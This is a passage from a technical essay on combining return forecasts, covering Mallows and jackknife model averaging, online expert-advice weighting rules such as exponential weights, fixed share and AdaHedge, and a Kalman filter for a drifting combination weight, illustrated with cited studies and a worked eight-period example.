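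Hansen's formula for the true optimal weight is equivalent to $1 - 1/E(F)$. Mallows averaging therefore replaces the expected value of $F$ with a single noisy observation. If the expected drop really is 6, the observed drop has a standard deviation of about 4.2. The weight is 0 when the observed drop is one standard deviation below its average and 0.71 when it is one above.

The table keeps the smaller model fixed and varies the fit of the larger one. The entries are weights on the larger model.

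| Residual sum of squares, larger model | $F$ | Mallows | Smoothed AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| 94 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| 88 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| 76 | 8 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Jackknife averaging also gives 0.50 in the second row if every period has the same leverage. BIC gives 0.02 because its penalty is 4.6 per coefficient, or 13.8 for the three extra predictors, and the better fit offsets only 6.2 of that. BIC weights approximate the probability that each model is the true one, under a prior in which nonzero coefficients are usually large. Under that prior, three relevant predictors would typically cut the residual sum of squares by about 300, so a drop of 6 looks much more like chance. Mallows weights instead estimate which mixture predicts best, so a predictor with a small real effect can get some weight.

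In Hansen's simulations, Mallows averaging usually had a lower squared error than BIC weights, and its advantage grew with the sample size. BIC weights did better when the sample was small and the predictors were weak, as measured by the true $R^2$. The smallest true $R^2$ tested was 0.1, well above what is usual for monthly returns, so the simulations don't show which method is better for someone trading on momentum.

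The number of added predictors also matters. In the nested case, Mallows averaging shrinks their slopes in the same way as the James–Stein estimator. By the James–Stein theorem, this kind of shrinkage has a lower expected squared error than the full regression, whatever the true slopes, if there are at least four added predictors. The example has only three, so this result doesn't cover it. Hansen later recommended grouping predictors before averaging nested models, and reported substantially lower squared error in simulations than from averaging over every nested model.

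### What the optimality theorems assume

Hansen proved that Mallows weights are asymptotically optimal. As the sample grows, their squared error divided by the lowest that any permitted weights could have achieved tends to 1. The 2007 proof assumes:

- independent observations with a constant error variance
- candidate models in a fixed order, each adding predictors to the one before
- weights in steps of $1/N$, and errors with at least $4(N+1)$ finite moments
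- no candidate model that is exactly right.

Even for weights in steps of one half, the moment condition requires twelve finite moments, and daily stock returns are usually estimated to have fewer than five. In *Least-squares forecast averaging*, Hansen (2008) suspects that this condition and the restriction to discrete weights are artefacts of the proof. *Least squares model averaging by Mallows criterion* (Wan, Zhang and Zou, 2010) extended the result to continuous weights and non-nested models. *On optimality of Mallows model averaging* (Peng, Li and Yang, 2023) proved it for continuous weights with large sets of candidate models.

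The condition that no model is exactly right matters more. If the three outside predictors are useless and momentum alone is the true model, Mallows averaging still gives the larger model that includes them a positive weight in about 39 percent of samples, and an average weight of 0.14 across all samples, however much data the forecaster has. *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging* (2025) notes that estimated weights can remain random in this way when several models are equally good. The BIC weight on the larger model would go to zero as the sample grows.

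A momentum signal consists of past outcomes, so the observations are not independent. Hansen (2008) showed that the Mallows criterion is still an approximately unbiased estimate of the one-period-ahead squared error if the series is stationary, but could not prove that the weights are optimal. Later proofs partly fill this gap. Zhang, Wan and Zou (2013), in *Model averaging by jackknife criterion in models with dependent data*, extended the jackknife result to dependent data, and *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging* cites a 2021 proof for Mallows weights when the series is an autoregression of infinite order. These results also require a stationary series.

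**Breaks.** If a relation changes during the sample, the weights describe an average of the old and new relations. Sun, Hong and colleagues (2021) let the weights change over time in *Time-varying model averaging*, and they point out that earlier averaging methods all used constant weights. Hansen (2007), in *Averaging Estimators for Regressions with a Possible Structural Break*, instead averages a regression with a break and one without. The weights depend on the ratio of a penalty to the largest $F$ statistic over all possible break dates, much like $1-1/F$ in the nested example. The average had a lower squared error than always allowing for a break or testing for one first.

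**Overlapping horizons.** When a forecaster predicts returns over the next $h$ months and updates every month, consecutive errors share most of their shocks. If the predictor barely changes over the horizon, each coefficient fits close to $h$ times as much noise as the Mallows penalty allows for. In the nested example, a two-period horizon would be enough for noise to account for the entire drop of 6, which would cut the weight from 0.5 to zero. The jackknife has the same problem because the neighbours of an omitted period contain part of its error. The remedy is to leave out the $h-1$ periods on each side as well.

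Hansen's 2008 simulations, which had 200 observations and no breaks, are a favourable test for Mallows averaging. It had a low squared error across the designs, and its worst shortfall against the best method was much smaller than that of equal weights, AIC and BIC weights, or Bates–Granger weights. Equal weights also did worse there than they often do on real data, because the candidate models included some very poor ones.

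### Weights for weak predictors

Most predictors of returns are so weak that a forecaster cannot be sure whether including them helps. In *Model Averaging in Predictive Regressions*, Liu and Kuo (2014) represent this by assuming that the true slopes shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ as the sample size $T$ grows. This keeps the bias from leaving out a predictor comparable in size to the estimation noise, as in the nested example. If the slopes were fixed, the bias would eventually become much larger than the noise, and the full regression would always forecast best.

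The optimal weights then minimise $w'Cw$, where the entry for models $m$ and $\ell$ is

$$c_{m\ell} = b_m'Q\,b_\ell + \mathrm{tr}(Q B_m \Omega B_\ell).$$

The first term is the product of the two models' biases, $b_m$ and $b_\ell$, weighted by $Q$, the average product matrix of the predictors. The second term is the covariance of the models' estimation noise. $B_m$ is the inverse of model $m$'s part of $Q$, padded with zeros, and $\Omega$ describes the noise, including any autocorrelation or changes in variance. The forecaster fits the full regression, uses its slopes to estimate the biases, and solves for non-negative weights that sum to one.

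Noise in the estimated slopes makes the squared biases too large. Liu and Kuo give one version that subtracts the expected excess and another that doesn't. In the nested example, the corrected version gives the larger model a weight of 0.50, the same as Mallows, and the uncorrected version gives 0.67. The uncorrected version did better in most of their simulations, but the corrected one did better when the true $R^2$ was close to zero, the relevant case for returns.

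They also forecast the quarterly US equity premium from 1965 to 2011, averaging over every combination of ten predictors. The uncorrected version cut squared error by 2.7 percent relative to the historical mean, with a p-value of 0.017. Mallows and jackknife weights also beat the historical mean consistently, but smoothed AIC and BIC weights did worse than it after 1997. Complete subset regression with four or five predictors did about as well as the new method, but other subset sizes did worse, and a forecaster would have had to know which size to use. The 2.7 percent probably overstates the gain to expect, because it comes from one of the two best methods in the comparison.

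### Constraints on the weights

Mallows weights need the non-negativity constraint. If the three outside predictors had cut the residual sum of squares by only 0.3, $F$ would be 0.1, and $1-1/F$ would put a weight of −9 on the larger model and 10 on the smaller one. Hansen (2008) warns that dropping the constraint leads to "terrible empirical performance".

For other criteria the case is less clear, since a negative weight can be right. Zou and colleagues compare free weights, weights that sum to one, weights between 0 and 1, and weights that satisfy both conditions. For weights from a regression on past forecasts, each extra constraint generally adds bias, because it can rule out the best weights, and reduces variance. Their ceilings on the expected squared error show the benefit:

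| Weights | Ceiling on the expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Free | None |
| Sum to one | None |
| Between 0 and 1 | Finite, but grows with the number of forecasts |
| Between 0 and 1, and sum to one | Finite, with no such growth |

Summing to one offers no protection against extreme weights, since −9 and 10 also sum to one.

However, these upper bounds on the error are loose. They depend on the size of the forecasts and describe the worst case, so they cannot show which constraint has the lowest error on a typical data set. Zou and colleagues suggest choosing the constraint that gives the shortest prediction intervals. This comparison needs a fairly long record of forecasts, and with a short record it seems better to impose both constraints.

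### Complete subset regression on stock returns

In *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns*, Brou and Luger (2026) tested complete subset regression on the monthly US equity premium. They used eight predictors, including the dividend-price ratio, the short-term interest rate and inflation, and re-estimated every regression on the previous 400 months. This gave 487 forecasts, from June 1981 to December 2021.

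The method had a lower squared error than the historical mean for subsets of one to four predictors, and a higher one for five or more. Averaging did better than selection. A single regression on the best subset, chosen on the first 400 months, had a higher squared error than the historical mean at every size.

Brou and Luger also tested a trading rule that holds stocks when the forecast is positive and the risk-free asset otherwise, with a cost of 0.1 percent per switch. One dollar grew to $98 with three predictors and $127 with five, compared with $105 for holding stocks throughout and $100 for a rule based on 12-month momentum. The rule uses only the sign of the forecast, so the five-predictor version could make the most money even though its squared error was worse than the historical mean's. The gap between $127 and $105 over four decades is about half a percentage point a year, which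 is too small to conclude much about the method.

They kept the subset size fixed throughout the test and noted other research in which the best size changes over time. Their new method, which models the sign and the size of the return separately, did better than complete subset regression on squared error and trading profits at most subset sizes. Adding a momentum indicator to the predictors did not change their main conclusions.

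### Correlated predictors

Smoothed AIC weights are vulnerable to near-duplicates for the same reason as Bayesian averaging with equal priors. Listing the larger model in the nested example twice raises its total weight from 0.52 to 0.69. Mallows and jackknife averaging keep the total at 0.50 because they score the combined forecast, which stays the same when the model's weight is split between copies.

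Near-duplicate predictors within a model lower its Mallows weight. Suppose a forecaster averages momentum alone with a model that adds three similar interest rates, and the first rate alone reduces the residual sum of squares from 100 to 94.2. The larger model gets a weight of 0.50 because its penalty still counts three coefficients. If the forecaster also includes a model with momentum and just the first rate, that model gets 0.83, momentum alone gets 0.17, and the model with all three rates gets zero. The forecaster should therefore include small models and, when the models are nested, add the most useful predictor of each group first.

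The Mallows penalty does not depend on how correlated the predictors are, because each coefficient adds $\sigma^2$ to the total variance of the fitted values. Two rates that always moved together therefore add no extra error in the past data. If they later diverge, the slope on the gap between them, which the data barely determined, starts to affect the forecast. Neither Mallows nor jackknife averaging can account for this in advance.

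Complete subset regression handles similar rates better, because small subsets seldom contain both. But it shrinks the slopes of uncorrelated predictors more than those of correlated ones. With two equally useful predictors of correlation $\rho$ and one predictor per regression ($\kappa = 1$), the averaged slopes are $(1+\rho)/2$ times the true ones, or 0.5 at zero correlation and 0.9 at 0.8. A momentum signal that is uncorrelated with the other predictors therefore loses the most. With eight predictors and $\kappa = 2$, it keeps only a quarter of its slope, while a group of similar rates keeps much more of its joint effect. A forecaster with good reason to trust momentum can avoid this loss by including it in every regression and forming subsets only from the outside predictors.

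*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* notes that Mallows and jackknife averaging do not produce model probabilities, so the forecaster cannot use MC³ to search a long list of models. Instead, the forecaster can keep some predictors in every model, transform the predictors so that they are uncorrelated, or screen out weak models first. Screening relies on the same data used to estimate the weights, and the usual methods ignore the uncertainty it adds.

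### The worked data

The two forecasts in the eight-period example have no fitted coefficients, so the penalties disappear. Mallows and jackknife averaging become the earlier regression with weights between 0 and 1 that sum to one. Starting from equal weights, their total squared error is 16.97 over all eight periods and 14.91 over the last four. Smoothed AIC and BIC weights are identical and proportional to $S^{-n/2}$, where $S$ is a forecast's past squared error over $n$ periods. Momentum's weight under both is 0.84 before the reversal and 0.07 after it. Their total squared error is 14.56 over all eight periods and 12.12 over the last four, compared with 8.44 and 5.75 for equal weights.

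## Expert tracking

Bayesian and frequentist averaging rest on assumptions about how the data arise. Prediction with expert advice, a branch of online learning, makes no such assumptions. It treats each forecast, or "expert", as a black box that issues one number per period, and seeks a weighting rule whose total loss stays close to that of the best expert in hindsight on any sequence of outcomes, including sequences with breaks. The gap between the two totals is called the regret. The guarantee is only relative, so if every expert misses a reversal, the combination misses it too.

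### Exponential weights

The basic rule, often called Hedge, multiplies each weight after every period by a factor that shrinks with the expert's loss. Let $f_{k,t}$ be expert $k$'s forecast for period $t$ and $L_{k,t}$ its total squared error up to and including that period. With $N$ experts, equal starting weights and a learning rate $\eta$, the weights are

$$w_{k,t} = \frac{e^{-\eta L_{k,t-1}}}{\sum_j e^{-\eta L_{j,t-1}}}.$$

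At a learning rate of zero, the weights stay equal. As the rate rises, the weight moves faster to whichever expert has the lowest total loss, and at an infinite rate the rule becomes model selection.

If the rate is low enough, the combined forecast's total squared error $\hat L_T$ satisfies

$$\hat L_T \le \min_k L_{k,T} + \frac{\ln N}{\eta}.$$

The proof takes four steps:

1. Let $W_t$ be the average of $e^{-\eta L_{k,t}}$ over the experts, so that $W_0 = 1$. From the formula for the weights, $W_t/W_{t-1} = \sum_k w_{k,t}\,e^{-\eta(y_t-f_{k,t})^2}$.
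2. As a function of the forecast $x$, $e^{-\eta(y_t-x)^2}$ is concave as long as the error is no larger than $1/\sqrt{2\eta}$. If every expert's error is within that limit, the function's value at the weighted average forecast is at least the weighted average of its values. Hence $e^{-\eta(y_t-\hat y_t)^2} \ge W_t/W_{t-1}$.
3. Multiplying over all periods gives $e^{-\eta\hat L_T} \ge W_T$. Since $W_T$ is an average of $N$ positive terms, it is at least $e^{-\eta L_{k,T}}/N$ for any expert $k$.
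4. Taking logarithms and dividing by $-\eta$ gives the bound.

The bound does not grow with the number of periods, so in the long run the average loss per period is no higher than the best expert's. But if errors can be as large as $B$, step 2 limits the learning rate to at most $1/(2B^2)$. At that maximum rate, the regret bound is $2B^2\ln N$.

On the worked data, a rate of 0.5 reproduces the weights from Bayesian averaging with an error variance of 1. In general, a rate of $\eta$ corresponds to normal errors with variance $1/(2\eta)$. At a rate of 0.5, the total squared error is 13.71, which is 5.71 more than the outside predictor's 8.00. The limit of $\ln 2/0.5 = 1.39$ on this excess does not apply, because a rate of 0.5 requires errors of at most 1, and momentum's error in period 5 is 3.5. An error of 3.5 requires a rate of at most $1/24.5$. At that rate the total squared error is 8.90,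 close to the 8.44 from equal weights, because the weight on momentum stays between 0.41 and 0.52. But the guarantee at that rate is nearly useless over eight periods, since it allows an excess of 17.

The safe rate corresponds to Bayesian averaging with a standard deviation equal to the largest possible error, so for returns it adjusts the weights very slowly. The errors of the earlier pair of return forecasts have a standard deviation of about 10. If errors can reach 40, the rate can be at most 1/3,200, and after twenty years of monthly data the better forecast would typically have a weight of 0.52. A forecaster who wants the guarantee therefore ends up close to the plain average, and can learn faster only by giving up the guarantee.

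For other convex losses, such as absolute error, the bound has an additional term. *From Many Models, One* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li, 2026) gives the full bound as $\ln N/\eta + \eta S^2T/8$, where $S$ is the largest gap between two experts' losses in one period. The learning rate that minimizes this bound is $\eta = \sqrt{8\ln N/(S^2T)}$. The regret can then grow with the square root of the number of periods, but its average per period still goes to zero.

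### Fixed share and a changing best expert

Exponential weighting is designed to forecast nearly as well as the single best expert over the whole sample, which is a poor target if momentum is best in trends and an external predictor is best at turns. An expert's weight also recovers slowly once it has fallen. In the worked data, two periods of better momentum forecasts raised the Bayesian weight on momentum only from 0.011 to 0.023.

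Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth's remedy, published in 1998, is called fixed share. After the usual update, the forecaster takes a small fraction $\alpha$ of all the weight and divides it equally among the experts. If $v_{k,t}$ is the weight after the usual update, the next weight is

$$w_{k,t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,v_{k,t} + \frac{\alpha}{N}.$$

No weight can fall below $\alpha/N$, so an expert that has done badly for a hundred periods can regain a large weight within a few.

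With a rate of 0.5 and a share of 0.1, the weight on momentum is 0.710 before period 5, 0.058 after it and 0.204 by period 8. The total loss falls from 13.71 to 12.41. About half of that improvement comes in period 5, because the share had kept the weight on momentum a little lower, and the other half comes from the faster recovery. Period 5 still accounts for 7.70 of the total, since no rule that learns from past losses can predict the reversal.

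The guarantee compares the combination with any sequence of experts that changes $m$ times. Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues (2012), in *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts*, prove it by treating every possible sequence as an expert in its own right and giving sequences with fewer changes more starting weight. For squared error and a rate within the limit, the same four steps give a regret of at most

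$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln N + m\ln\frac{N}{\alpha} + (T-m-1)\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right].$$

With two experts and a share of 0.1, each change of best expert adds 3.0 to the bracket and each period without a change adds 0.105. With a share of 0.01, a change adds 5.3 and a period without one adds 0.01. The best share is $m/(T-1)$, the frequency of changes, which the forecaster has to guess.

Fixed share is also an exact Bayesian calculation for a hidden switching process. Suppose that in each period one expert is right, meaning that the outcome is its forecast plus normal noise with variance $1/(2\eta)$. The right expert stays the same with probability $1-\alpha+\alpha/N$ and otherwise switches to another at random. The loss update is then Bayes' rule, and the share update carries the probabilities forward one period. In the worked example, a share of 0.1 means a 5 percent chance of a switch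 per period, or one switch every twenty periods on average. Christensen and colleagues' model has the same structure, with a hidden trend in place of a hidden expert.

Yusupova, Pavlidis and Pavlidis (2019), *Adaptive Dynamic Model Averaging with an Application to House Price Forecasting*, simulated what can happen without a share. They generated data from each of three models in turn, for 100 periods each. The Bayesian weights stayed almost entirely on the first model for all 300 periods, because the computer had rounded the other two weights to zero. This happened even with a forgetting factor of 0.99, which discounts old evidence. With a factor of 0.9, the weights responded slowly to the first change and not at all to the second. The speed of adaptation depended critically on a tiny constant that some programs add to every weight, which works much like a share. Yusupova and colleagues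 replaced the Bayesian weights with ConfHedge, an expert-advice rule that has no parameters to set and has a bound on its loss relative to the best sequence of models. Combined with forgetting factors that adapt to the data, it forecast quarterly UK house prices more accurately than an autoregression and other versions of the Bayesian method.

### Competing with the best mixture

The best single expert may be much worse than the best fixed mixture. Suppose one forecast is always 3 too high and another is always 1 too low. Exponential weighting eventually puts all the weight on the second forecast and is then 1 too low in every period, although a mixture with a quarter of the weight on the first would be exactly right.

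The gradient version of the rule fixes this by replacing each expert's squared error with the slope of the combined forecast's squared error in the direction of that expert:

$$\tilde\ell_{k,t} = 2(\hat y_t - y_t)\,f_{k,t}.$$

If the combined forecast was too high, experts with lower forecasts gain weight, regardless of their individual accuracy. In the example, the weights stop changing when the combined error is zero.

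The squared error is convex, so for any fixed mixture with forecast $q_t$,

$$(y_t-\hat y_t)^2 - (y_t-q_t)^2 \le 2(\hat y_t-y_t)(\hat y_t-q_t).$$

The right-hand side is linear in the mixture's weights, so a regret bound against every single expert on the new losses also holds against every mixture on the original losses. However, linear losses lack the concavity used in step 2, so the regret can grow with the square root of the number of periods. The weights are still between 0 and 1, which rules out the negative weights that are sometimes optimal for highly correlated forecasts.

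### Rules that set their own learning rate

The forecaster seldom knows the largest possible error in advance, and a single learning rate may not suit both calm and turbulent periods. Several rules therefore set the rate from the observed losses. *Improved Second-Order Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice* derives a bound for exponential weights with a time-varying rate. The bound's main term depends on how much the experts' results have varied rather than on the number of periods, and the analysis covers cases where the range of results is unknown.

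AdaHedge is a later rule of this kind. Each period, it records how far the weighted average of the experts' losses exceeds $-\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\sum_k w_{k,t}e^{-\eta\ell_{k,t}}$, where $\ell_{k,t}$ is expert $k$'s loss in that period. The difference is never negative and is large when a heavily weighted expert does unexpectedly badly. The next rate is $\ln N$ divided by the sum of these differences so far, so the rate starts high and drops after a shock.

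Other rules give each expert its own rate. ML-Poly, from Gaillard, Stoltz and van Erven (2014), *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses*, gives weight only to experts whose total loss so far is lower than the combination's. Their weights are proportional to their rate times the combination's regret against them. An expert's rate is 1/(1 + S), where S is the sum of squared differences between the combination's loss and the expert's. The regret bound for each expert depends on these differences, so regret is small against an expert whose losses stay close to the combination's.

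Bernstein online aggregation adds a penalty for erratic losses. If $d$ is an expert's loss minus the weighted average loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate, the rule multiplies the expert's weight by $e^{-\eta d(1+\eta d)}$ and rescales. The factor is 0.47 when $\eta d = 0.5$ and 1.28 when $\eta d = -0.5$, compared with 0.61 and 1.65 under ordinary exponential weights. An expert with alternating good and bad periods therefore loses weight. *Optimal learning with Bernstein Online Aggregation* (Wintenberger, 2014) shows that with independent data the excess risk shrinks at the best possible rate with high probability, while ordinary exponential weights achieve that rate only on average. A fully adaptive version estimates the range of each expert's losses as the data arrive.

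The table compares these approaches on the worked data. ML-Poly requires losses between 0 and 1, so it uses squared errors divided by 12.25, a figure the forecaster would not know in advance.

| Rule | Weight on momentum, period 5 | Period 6 | Period 8 | Squared error, periods 1 to 8 | Squared error, periods 5 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights, rate 0.5 | 0.755 | 0.011 | 0.023 | 13.71 | 11.22 |
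| Exponential weights, rate 1/24.5 | 0.523 | 0.409 | 0.424 | 8.90 | 6.23 |
| Fixed share, rate 0.5, share 0.1 | 0.710 | 0.058 | 0.204 | 12.41 | 9.89 |
| Gradient weights, rate 0.5 | 0.742 | 0.002 | 0.016 | 13.59 | 11.09 |
| AdaHedge | 0.967 | 0.334 | 0.361 | 15.04 | 12.82 |
| ML-Poly | 1.000 | 0.069 | 0.253 | 16.33 | 14.27 |
| Equal weights | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 8.44 | 5.75 |

The self-tuning rules do worst because the four calm periods left their learning rates high. AdaHedge's rate is 1.50 going into the reversal and 0.08 after it. Adjusting this way is sensible over hundreds of periods, but here the rate falls too late.

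### Abstaining and duplicated experts in electricity forecasting

A forecaster might want to use an outside predictor only around economic announcements, or a momentum signal only when no recent break is suspected. Expert rules can handle this by letting experts abstain, or "sleep". The combination then uses only the active experts and rescales their weights to sum to one. Regret against an expert counts only the periods when that expert was active.

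Gaillard and colleagues show how to adapt any expert rule to sleeping experts. The forecaster assigns a sleeping expert the same loss as the combination, so the regret against that expert doesn't change. The method extends to experts that report a confidence $I$ between 0 and 1. The forecaster multiplies each expert's weight by its $I$, rescales the weights to sum to 1, and records a loss for each expert of $I$ times its own loss plus $1-I$ times the combination's.

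Devaine and colleagues tested such rules on Slovak and French electricity demand. The Slovak data covered 2005 to 2007 and had 35 experts, whose construction is unknown. The Slovak test used only the hour from 11:00 to 12:00 each day. The French data had 24 experts and covered half-hourly demand on 320 days in 2007 and 2008. The French forecasts for the next 24 hours had to be ready at noon, so the weights changed only once a day.

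The theoretically optimal learning rates performed poorly. On the Slovak data, the best rate for the gradient version was about 5,000 times the theoretical one, and the theoretical rate was so low that the combination was practically the plain average. The theoretical rates are designed for the worst possible sequence of outcomes, and real demand is far from that worst case. Devaine and colleagues ran the rule with a grid of rates and, in each period, used the rate with the lowest loss so far. This tuning has no theoretical guarantee. The table gives root mean squared errors, with all rules tuned this way.

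| Method | Slovak demand (MW) | French demand (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights on active experts | 31.1 | 0.724 |
| Best single expert in hindsight | 30.4 | 0.782 |
| Best fixed mixture in hindsight | 29.2 | 0.683 |
| Exponential weights | 30.7 | 0.724 |
| Exponential weights, gradient version | 28.4 | 0.640 |
| Fixed share | 27.8 | 0.658 |
| Fixed share, gradient version | 28.5 | 0.623 |

Ordinary exponential weights barely improved on the plain average. The gradient version and fixed share both beat the best fixed mixture, which a forecaster could not have known in advance. They could do this because their weights change over time. On the French data, the rules also made fewer large errors than the best expert or the best mixture. The evidence is strong for electricity demand, where forecasters have many accurate models and the best one varies with the season and the hour. It transfers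 less obviously to returns, where there is much less difference between experts for the weights to exploit.

The French experts also included near-duplicates. Fifteen were variants of one regression model, eight were variants of another, and one used a different method. Equal starting weights therefore gave the first group 63 percent of the total. Devaine and colleagues tried "fair" starting weights of one third per group, which makes only a minor change to the regret bound, replacing $\ln N$ with the logarithm of 1 divided by the expert's starting weight. The fair weights reduced the error of ordinary exponential weights from 0.724 to 0.696 but made almost no difference to the gradient version (0.640 against 0.644). This is probably because the gradient version's best learning rate was at least a hundred times higher, so the effect of the starting weights wore off quickly. With a low rate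 or a short sample, a forecaster with one momentum signal and several similar interest rates should set the starting weights by group.

### A thousand experts for GDP growth

Ballarin and colleagues tested expert rules in a setting closer to financial forecasting, with a noisy target and little data. They forecast quarterly US GDP growth one quarter ahead over 48 quarters. The experts were 1,000 echo state networks, which are recurrent neural networks whose internal weights are random and fixed, so only the output layer needs fitting. They repeated the test for sixteen designs, which combined four network types with four ways of varying the networks.

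The plain average had a squared error between 0.73 and 0.92 times that of a forecast from the historical mean. AdaHedge's ratio ranged from 0.48 to 0.71, and it beat both the plain average and a simple autoregression (0.76) in all sixteen designs. Always using the expert with the lowest loss so far does badly on the worked data, but here it often beat AdaHedge, with a best ratio of 0.47. However, it was less reliable, with two ratios of about 0.90 that were worse than the plain average's.

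Following the leader works when some experts are persistently better than others. Ballarin and colleagues prove that its expected regret then stays below a fixed limit however long the sample, even if losses are correlated over time, provided they are stationary. With independent losses between 0 and 1, one such limit is $2 + (2\ln N + 4)/\Delta^2$, where $N$ is the number of experts and $\Delta$ is the gap between the expected losses of the best expert and the runner-up. For 1,000 experts and a gap of 0.01, this limit is about 178,000, but the total loss over 48 quarters cannot exceed 48. The limit is therefore too loose to explain the result. The sixteen designs are also not independent tests, because they share the same 48 outcomes. Still, the study is a clear counterexample to the rule of thumb that equal weights are hard to beat. Equal weights probably did worse here because many of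 the 1,000 networks were poor enough to be worth dropping.

### Late and revised outcomes

The guarantees above assume that the forecaster sees each loss before setting the next weights, but the loss on a twelve-month-ahead forecast is not known until a year later. With a fixed delay, the bound for exponential weights has the same form but is looser, as if the sample were longer by a factor of about the length of the delay. After a reversal, the weights also keep reflecting the old regime until the first forecasts that missed the reversal can be scored.

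Kim and colleagues studied this problem for "frozen" forecasters, meaning models that the user cannot retrain. Their goal was to improve such a forecast without ever making it much worse. They combined three experts by exponential weights:

- the frozen forecast itself
- a corrected forecast, with a correction fitted once on the training data
- a corrected forecast whose correction keeps learning from new errors

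They used a loss to update the weights only after the whole forecast horizon had passed. They divided losses by the frozen model's past squared error and used a learning rate of 0.1 everywhere. To avoid starting from equal weights, they first ran the same updates on a separate stretch of earlier data.

The main test covered seven benchmark data sets, including weather, electricity use and exchange rates, with four frozen models each and a horizon of 96 steps. Over these 28 pairs, the combination cut squared error by 4.0 percent on average and by up to 11.5 percent. In the worst case it raised the error by 0.15 percent, a measured figure that does not follow from the regret bound. Equal weights on the same experts cut the error by 1.5 percent on average but raised it by 9.1 percent in the worst case. The correction fitted once never raised the error, but it cut it by only 2.2 percent on average.

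The early practice run matters because the combination cannot correct bad starting weights until the first losses arrive. For one exchange rate model, the correction that keeps learning raised squared error by 65 percent when used alone. Combining it with the frozen forecast, starting from equal weights, gave a result 5.8 percent worse than the frozen forecast. After the practice run, the correction started with almost no weight, and the combination was no longer worse than the frozen forecast.

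Kim and colleagues then corrected the day-ahead demand forecasts that grid operators publish for seven European zones. The operators release a provisional demand figure within an hour and a settled one up to three months later. The table shows the percentage change in squared error relative to the operator's forecast, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Zone | Average revision of the outcome (%) | Learning correction alone, provisional outcome | Combination, provisional outcome | Combination trained on provisional outcome, scored on settled | Combination trained on settled outcome, 30 days late, scored on settled |
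|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 0.6 | −57.5 | −57.3 | −53.2 | −46.9 |
| Portugal | 2.2 | +1.1 | −2.4 | −0.1 | −9.2 |
| Croatia | 2.6 | +35.2 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −15.7 |
| Belgium | 3.2 | +20.6 | −0.1 | +0.2 | −6.5 |
| Denmark | 3.9 | +84.9 | −0.5 | +0.4 | −11.2 |
| Germany | 5.9 | −20.5 | −25.0 | −25.0 | −43.7 |
| Italy | 9.4 | +48.2 | −10.1 | +6.2 | −50.2 |

When scored on the provisional outcome, the combination improved the forecasts in all seven zones, although the learning correction alone was harmful in five. When scored on the settled outcome, the same combination made the forecasts worse in three zones. If a revision adds the same amount $b$ to every expert's error, it adds $b$ to the combined error for any weights that sum to one, so no reweighting can remove it. Training on the settled figures restored the gain in all seven zones, even with a 30-day delay. For economic predictors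 such as GDP or inflation, the forecaster should therefore decide which release counts as the outcome and compute the losses from it, even if it arrives later.

The limit on losses failed in several other experiments. Adding an expert that adapted quickly turned the worst result with one of the frozen models from a 0.3 percent gain into a 1.2 percent loss. On one data set, the four-expert combination was worse than each of its own experts. The expert had already changed by the time a loss arrived, so its weight reflected an earlier version. When Kim and colleagues slowed the expert's learning tenfold, the harm disappeared. A momentum model refit weekly but used to forecast a year ahead has the same problem.

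In another case, too little data remained to fit the learning correction. With 120 observations for a horizon of 192 steps, the practice run put more than 96 percent of the weight on a bad expert in four of five runs. The combination ended 23 percent worse than the frozen forecast. The weights recovered once losses came in, but the first 192 forecasts had already caused most of that gap.

The most tempting addition was a fourth expert that corrects the forecast by adding the average of recent errors. It raised the average gain in the load zones from 13.7 to 20.9 percent, but made the forecast for Denmark 5.0 percent worse than the operator's. The correction had done well in the practice run and started with 60 percent of the weight, but it stopped working just afterwards.

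More elaborate weighting rules would not have helped much. Kim and colleagues replayed the benchmarks with fixed share and Bernstein aggregation. Fixed share came within 0.05 percentage points of exponential weights when the share was very small, but was 1.41 points worse with a share of 0.01. Fixed share had helped in the earlier electricity study. It probably did not help here because the best of the three experts seldom changed during a test, so the share mostly moved weight to worse experts. Bernstein aggregation came within 0.15 points of exponential weights, but it fell behind on the load data when outcomes arrived 30 days late, because its rates favoured recent evidence that the delay had made stale.

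## Filtering the weights over time

A filter assumes something about how the best weight changes, here that it is a hidden number that drifts from period to period. Expert rules make no such assumption and adjust the weights in response to losses. Unlike expert rules, a filter also estimates how uncertain the weight is.

### A Kalman filter for one weight

Let $w_t$ be the weight on momentum in period $t$, and let $x_t$ be the gap between the two forecasts, momentum minus the outside predictor. The formula for the combined forecast can be rearranged into a regression with a moving coefficient:

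$$y_t - \hat y^{(2)}_t = w_t x_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad w_t = w_{t-1} + \eta_t.$$

The noise $\varepsilon_t$ has variance $\sigma^2$, and the change in the weight, $\eta_t$, has variance $q$, the drift variance. The second equation makes the weight a random walk. The Kalman filter keeps an estimate $\hat w$ of the weight and a variance $P$ for that estimate, and updates both each period:

1. Keep the old estimate, but add the drift variance to its uncertainty: $R_t = P_{t-1} + q$.
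2. Forecast $\hat y_t = \hat y^{(2)}_t + \hat w_{t-1}x_t$. When the outcome arrives, compute the error $e_t = y_t - \hat y_t$.
3. Compute the gain, $K_t = R_t x_t/(\sigma^2 + x_t^2R_t)$.
4. Update the weight to $\hat w_t = \hat w_{t-1} + K_t e_t$ and its variance to $P_t = \sigma^2R_t/(\sigma^2+x_t^2R_t)$.

The denominator is the variance of the forecast error, which comes partly from noise and partly from not knowing the weight. When the forecasts agree, the gain is zero, because the outcome then provides no information about the weight. The outcome is more informative when the forecasts are further apart.

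For the worked data, suppose the estimated weight in period 1 is 0.5 with variance 0.25, the drift variance is 0.05, and the noise variance is 1. The two forecasts agree in period 1, so the weight stays at 0.5. In period 2 the combined forecast is 1.75 and the outcome is 1. The gain is −0.14, so the error of −0.75 raises the weight to 0.605. Momentum does well again in the next two periods, which raises the weight to 0.816.

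In period 5 the combined forecast is 1.04 and the outcome is −2. The gap between the forecasts is 2.5, the gain is 0.28, and the weight drops by 0.85 to −0.037. It then recovers to 0.226 by period 8. The total loss is 14.10, and period 5 accounts for 9.23 of it.

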